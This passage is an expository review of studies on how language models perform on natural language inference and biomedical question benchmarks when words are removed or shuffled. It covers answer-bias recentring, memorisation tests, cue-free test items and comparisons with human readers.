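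One pair that BERT correctly labelled as a contradiction had the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". The pair makes little sense, but "not all" and "every single" still contradict each other, so a person might also have guessed the label.

A follow-up study, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022), tested whether RoBERTa could guess the missing words. It guessed a noun correctly 34.1% of the time when only that noun was missing from the sentence, and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too. Guessing can therefore explain only part of the surviving accuracy. On film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 87.3% without nouns, but the remaining words were often enough to classify a review, since one that still contains "awful" is clearly negative.

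Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the experiments with eight large language models. They ran four open-weight models themselves and used the other four through their providers' servers. For comparison, they also tested older BERT-style models fine-tuned for each task. Their 19 kinds of corruption included removing a word class, shuffling the words and removing the premise.

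The table shows clean accuracy and above-chance retention without nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| System | MNLI, clean | MNLI, kept | ANLI, clean | ANLI, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
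| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size matters little, since the two OLMo models keep similar percentages.

Part of the gap may come from heavier damage to ANLI. In the word counts Talman and colleagues published in 2021, nouns make up a third of the words in the eight classes they removed from MNLI, but about half of the words in those classes in ANLI's first two rounds. The gap remains, however, under shuffling, which affects all words in both benchmarks. The four open-weight models then keep 32% to 52% of their performance on MNLI and 2% to 18% on ANLI.

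The gap between MNLI and ANLI also depends on which words are missing, and it can reverse. Without verbs, DeepSeek keeps 64% on MNLI and 58% on ANLI. Without adverbs, the open-weight models keep more on ANLI (82% to 84%) than on MNLI (73% to 77%).

Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, keeps nearly as much of its performance on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral Large 3 keeps only about 1.6 times as much. Grok's result is tentative because they tested it on 400 items per task, so the MNLI figure has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. Grok's provider also doesn't return answer scores, so they could not correct for a bias that strongly affected some other models.

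### Answer bias and recentring

Damaged input can push a model towards one answer. DeepSeek's most frequent answer accounts for 52% of its replies on clean MNLI pairs and 87% when the nouns are removed. A model that almost always gives the same answer has accuracy close to chance, even if the scores it assigns to the other answers still rise and fall with the evidence.

To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use recentring. They score each possible answer to each damaged item by the logarithm of the probability the model assigns it. They then average each answer's score over all items with the same kind of damage and subtract that average from the answer's score on each of those items. The answer with the highest remaining score counts as the model's choice.

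The scores below are constructed. They belong to three damaged items, each with a different correct answer.

| Correct answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −0.9 | −0.7 | −2.7 | Neutral |
| Neutral | −2.3 | −0.2 | −3.0 | Neutral |
| Contradiction | −2.5 | −0.6 | −1.2 | Neutral |
| Average score | −1.9 | −0.5 | −2.3 | |

The model chooses "neutral" every time and gets one item in three right, which is no better than guessing. Subtracting the averages gives these scores:

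| Correct answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | +1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | Entailment |
| Neutral | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.7 | Neutral |
| Contradiction | −0.6 | −0.1 | +1.1 | Contradiction |

All three choices are now correct. The scores already contained the information, but a constant preference for "neutral" hid it.

When nouns are removed from MNLI, DeepSeek keeps 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, far past the point where half is lost. After recentring, it keeps 49%, almost exactly at that point. The main results use recentred retention scores for the open-weight models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but raw scores for Mistral Large 3 and Grok. The raw scores may understate how much information those two models keep.

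Recentring doesn't use the correct answers, but it works best when each possible answer is correct about equally often. If 90% of the pairs were entailments, it would penalise a model for rightly preferring that answer. It also needs a batch of items with the same damage. Someone who asks a chatbot one garbled question gets the biased answer, so raw accuracy is a better guide to what users experience, while recentred accuracy better shows how much of the input's information still reaches the model's scores.

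### Tests for memorisation

A model that has memorised a benchmark can appear robust to corruption. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The model still answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, and it reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, it answered 2.0% correctly and reproduced the missing text for none. A corruption curve based only on MATH-500 would have made the model look highly robust to deleted text.

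Truncated questions are an imperfect test of memorization because short endings are often predictable from the rest of the problem, as Anand (2026) found in *How Much Is Left Matters*. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to recall 31.5% of endings with at most eight words, but 5.5% of those with at least 25. On competition problems newer than every model tested, models reproduced some endings exactly when given 80% of the problem, but none when given 60%. The lack of matches at 60% supports the result from Wu and colleagues.

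The test can also miss memorisation. Two models fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5-Math family recited almost nothing, but they may still have benefited from problems their parent models were trained on. Anand therefore treats low recitation as only weak evidence that a model has not memorised the problems.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three other indicators on the inference benchmarks. They hid a word and had Qwen3.8-27B predict it, choosing words that didn't appear elsewhere in the pair so that the model couldn't copy them. It succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI. They then measured OLMo 3 32B's surprisal on the least likely words in each item, which was lowest for the first two rounds of ANLI.

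Finally, they searched the public training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found matches for 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. Those ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so the matches show that the models had been trained on the source text. Long hypotheses from either benchmark rarely appeared. If familiarity with the text made models robust, accuracy should have held up better on ANLI than on MNLI.

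Items with familiar premises were no more robust than the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons had a 95% interval that excluded zero, some favoring familiar premises and others favoring the rest. Chance alone would produce about four.

However, exact matching misses reworded copies. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes Chinese translations of MATH-500 problems that appeared in training data and shared almost no word sequences with the originals. Test items written after the model was trained are a stronger control, because the model can't have memorised them.

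### New items with and without cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not among those tested wrote most of the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the candidate items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended one. The final 368 include 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid known cues, and 52 pairs taken from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

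The robustness on MNLI should disappear on all the new items if it came from memorisation, but persist on the items in MNLI's style if it came from cues. The table shows above-chance retention after two kinds of damage.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
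| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not tested | not tested |

When nouns are removed, all eight models keep more of their accuracy on the items in MNLI's style than on those in the other style, and about as much as on MNLI itself. This is strong evidence that robustness on MNLI doesn't require memorisation. The gap between the two styles is less certain for any one model. There are so few items that each model's gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so DeepSeek's 4-point gap could easily be chance.

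The advantage reverses when the corruption leaves only nouns and verbs, removing function words such as "no", "every" and "not". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the reversal as a sign that function words carry MNLI's cues. In the new items, 39% of contradictions in MNLI's style contain a negation word, but none of the cue-free contradictions do.

Another possible explanation for the reversal is that removing "not" changes a sentence's meaning. Suppose the premise is "The museum opened on Friday" and the hypothesis is "The museum did not open on Friday". Keeping only the nouns and verbs turns the hypothesis into "museum did open Friday", which the premise seems to support. Even a model that understood both sentences would then be marked wrong, because the original label no longer fits. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model had been using "not" as a shortcut. The cue-free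 hypotheses were also longer, which may have made them less sensitive to corruption.

A separate test isolates the cues better. The researchers trained a simple classifier on MNLI hypotheses alone. It labels 54.3% of MNLI items correctly, when chance is about 33%, so the hypotheses must contain cues. On the new items in MNLI's style, removing nouns lowers the models' accuracy by 11 to 28 points less when the classifier labels the item correctly than when it doesn't. The 95% interval for this difference excludes zero for seven of the eight models.

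On MNLI itself, the same comparison gives mixed results. When nouns are removed, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy falls 7.5 points less on the items that the classifier solves than on the others, but GPT-4o's falls 9.2 points more. Cues therefore convincingly explain the robustness of some open-weight models, but the robustness of the server-based models on MNLI remains partly unexplained.

The models may still understand the sentences. All eight correctly label more than 93% of undamaged cue-free items. A model can be capable of the inference an MNLI item requires and still get that item right from a cue.

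### Removing the evidence altogether

Another control removes text that should be necessary and measures the remaining accuracy. Without the premise, the six models with recentred scores keep 17% to 39% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. If accuracy without the premise replaces chance as the floor, OLMo 3 32B keeps 51% without nouns instead of 70%, and DeepSeek keeps 28% instead of 49%. The adjustment is rough because removing nouns also damages the hypothesis, which removing the premise leaves intact.

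On ANLI, five of the six models do better with only the intact hypothesis than with both sentences stripped of nouns. GPT-4o keeps 37% with the hypothesis alone and 26% without nouns. ANLI's hypotheses may still contain weak cues, or the models may already know the relevant facts. Nouns name the people and places involved, so a model can't use what it knows about them once the nouns are gone.

Knowledge is the more likely explanation for the performance that survives on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 yes/no questions and measured how reliably models gave higher "yes" scores to questions whose answer was yes. Without the evidence passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, which suggests that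 the questions contain few cues to their answers.

On BioASQ, corrupting the evidence would never halve performance by this measure, because the models keep more than half of their performance with no evidence at all. A researcher who tested only up to 50% corruption might report the half-loss level as ">50%" and conclude that the models read damaged text well. Testing with the evidence removed would reveal the mistake.

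### From word classes to a half-loss level

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis remove either all the words of a class or none, so their study gives single points rather than corruption curves. The points still show that the corruption level at which half of performance is lost depends on the benchmark. When nouns are removed, all nine systems in the main table lose more than half of their above-chance accuracy on ANLI, but only four do on MNLI.

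They also show why a corruption rate measured in words can hide large differences. The shares below come from the 2021 word counts for the MNLI test pairs, and the losses are for BERT.

| Words removed | Share of all words | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 5% | 11.3 points |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 10% | 4.4 points |
| Verbs | 18% | 9.8 points |
| Nouns | 25% | 13.9 points |

Removing adverbs, which include "not", does more than twice as much harm as removing determiners, although adverbs are only about half as common. Random deletion of 10% would remove a mixture of both.

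These results don't show how accuracy would fall if 10%, 20% or 30% of the nouns were removed, or whether models would rank differently by half-loss level on items with and without cues. The study also did not include typos. Typos may leave cues such as "not" readable at low rates but destroy them at high rates, so accuracy could fall for different reasons at different points on the same curve.

### People reading the same damaged text

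Claims that damaged text is unintelligible need to be tested on human readers. The volunteers in the 2026 study saw only undamaged items, so the study has no human score for pairs without nouns.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) compares human and model accuracy on shuffled sentences. Two experts labelled 200 shuffled MNLI pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but the researchers had selected them for that reason, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage. For pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly in their normal order, it was right on 70.7% of all shuffles, while the experts scored 64.9% and 41.1% on the pairs of this kind that they labelled. The experts' scores also differ so much that two people are too few to set a human standard.

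For some kinds of damage, researchers have measured how well people read text at several corruption levels. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of characters with similar-looking ones, such as "ê" for "e". Six people typed what they thought the original said. Even at 80%, they got at least 93% of characters right on average, so the human half-loss level on this measure would be above 80%. Errors rose with the damage, but people also made copying mistakes on clean text, so their accuracy on clean text needs measuring too.

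Hearing researchers also use a 50% threshold for reading. In the text reception threshold test, a person reads aloud sentences partly covered by black bars. The test adjusts the bars after each sentence, much as speech tests adjust the noise, to find the share of visible text at which the person reads half of the sentences entirely correctly, according to *In a Concurrent Memory and Auditory Perception Task, the Pupil Dilation Response*. In an English version, *Factors Underlying Individual Differences in Speech-Recognition Threshold (SRT) in Noise* averages the visible share over the last nine of 13 sentences in each of four runs.

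These tests measure whether people can restore or read the words, so their thresholds aren't comparable with a model's accuracy on questions. A proper human reference curve would give people and models the same questions, damaged in the same ways and at the same rates. Each person should see only one version of a question, because a lightly damaged version would reveal words missing from a more heavily damaged one.

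A model that outperforms people on corrupted text may still be relying on the text itself. GPT-4 can unscramble sentences that most readers would find very hard, and its results on the news questions suggest that it does so by reading the letters. A gap between people and models is a reason to run the other controls, starting with new questions and a version of the test without the evidence.
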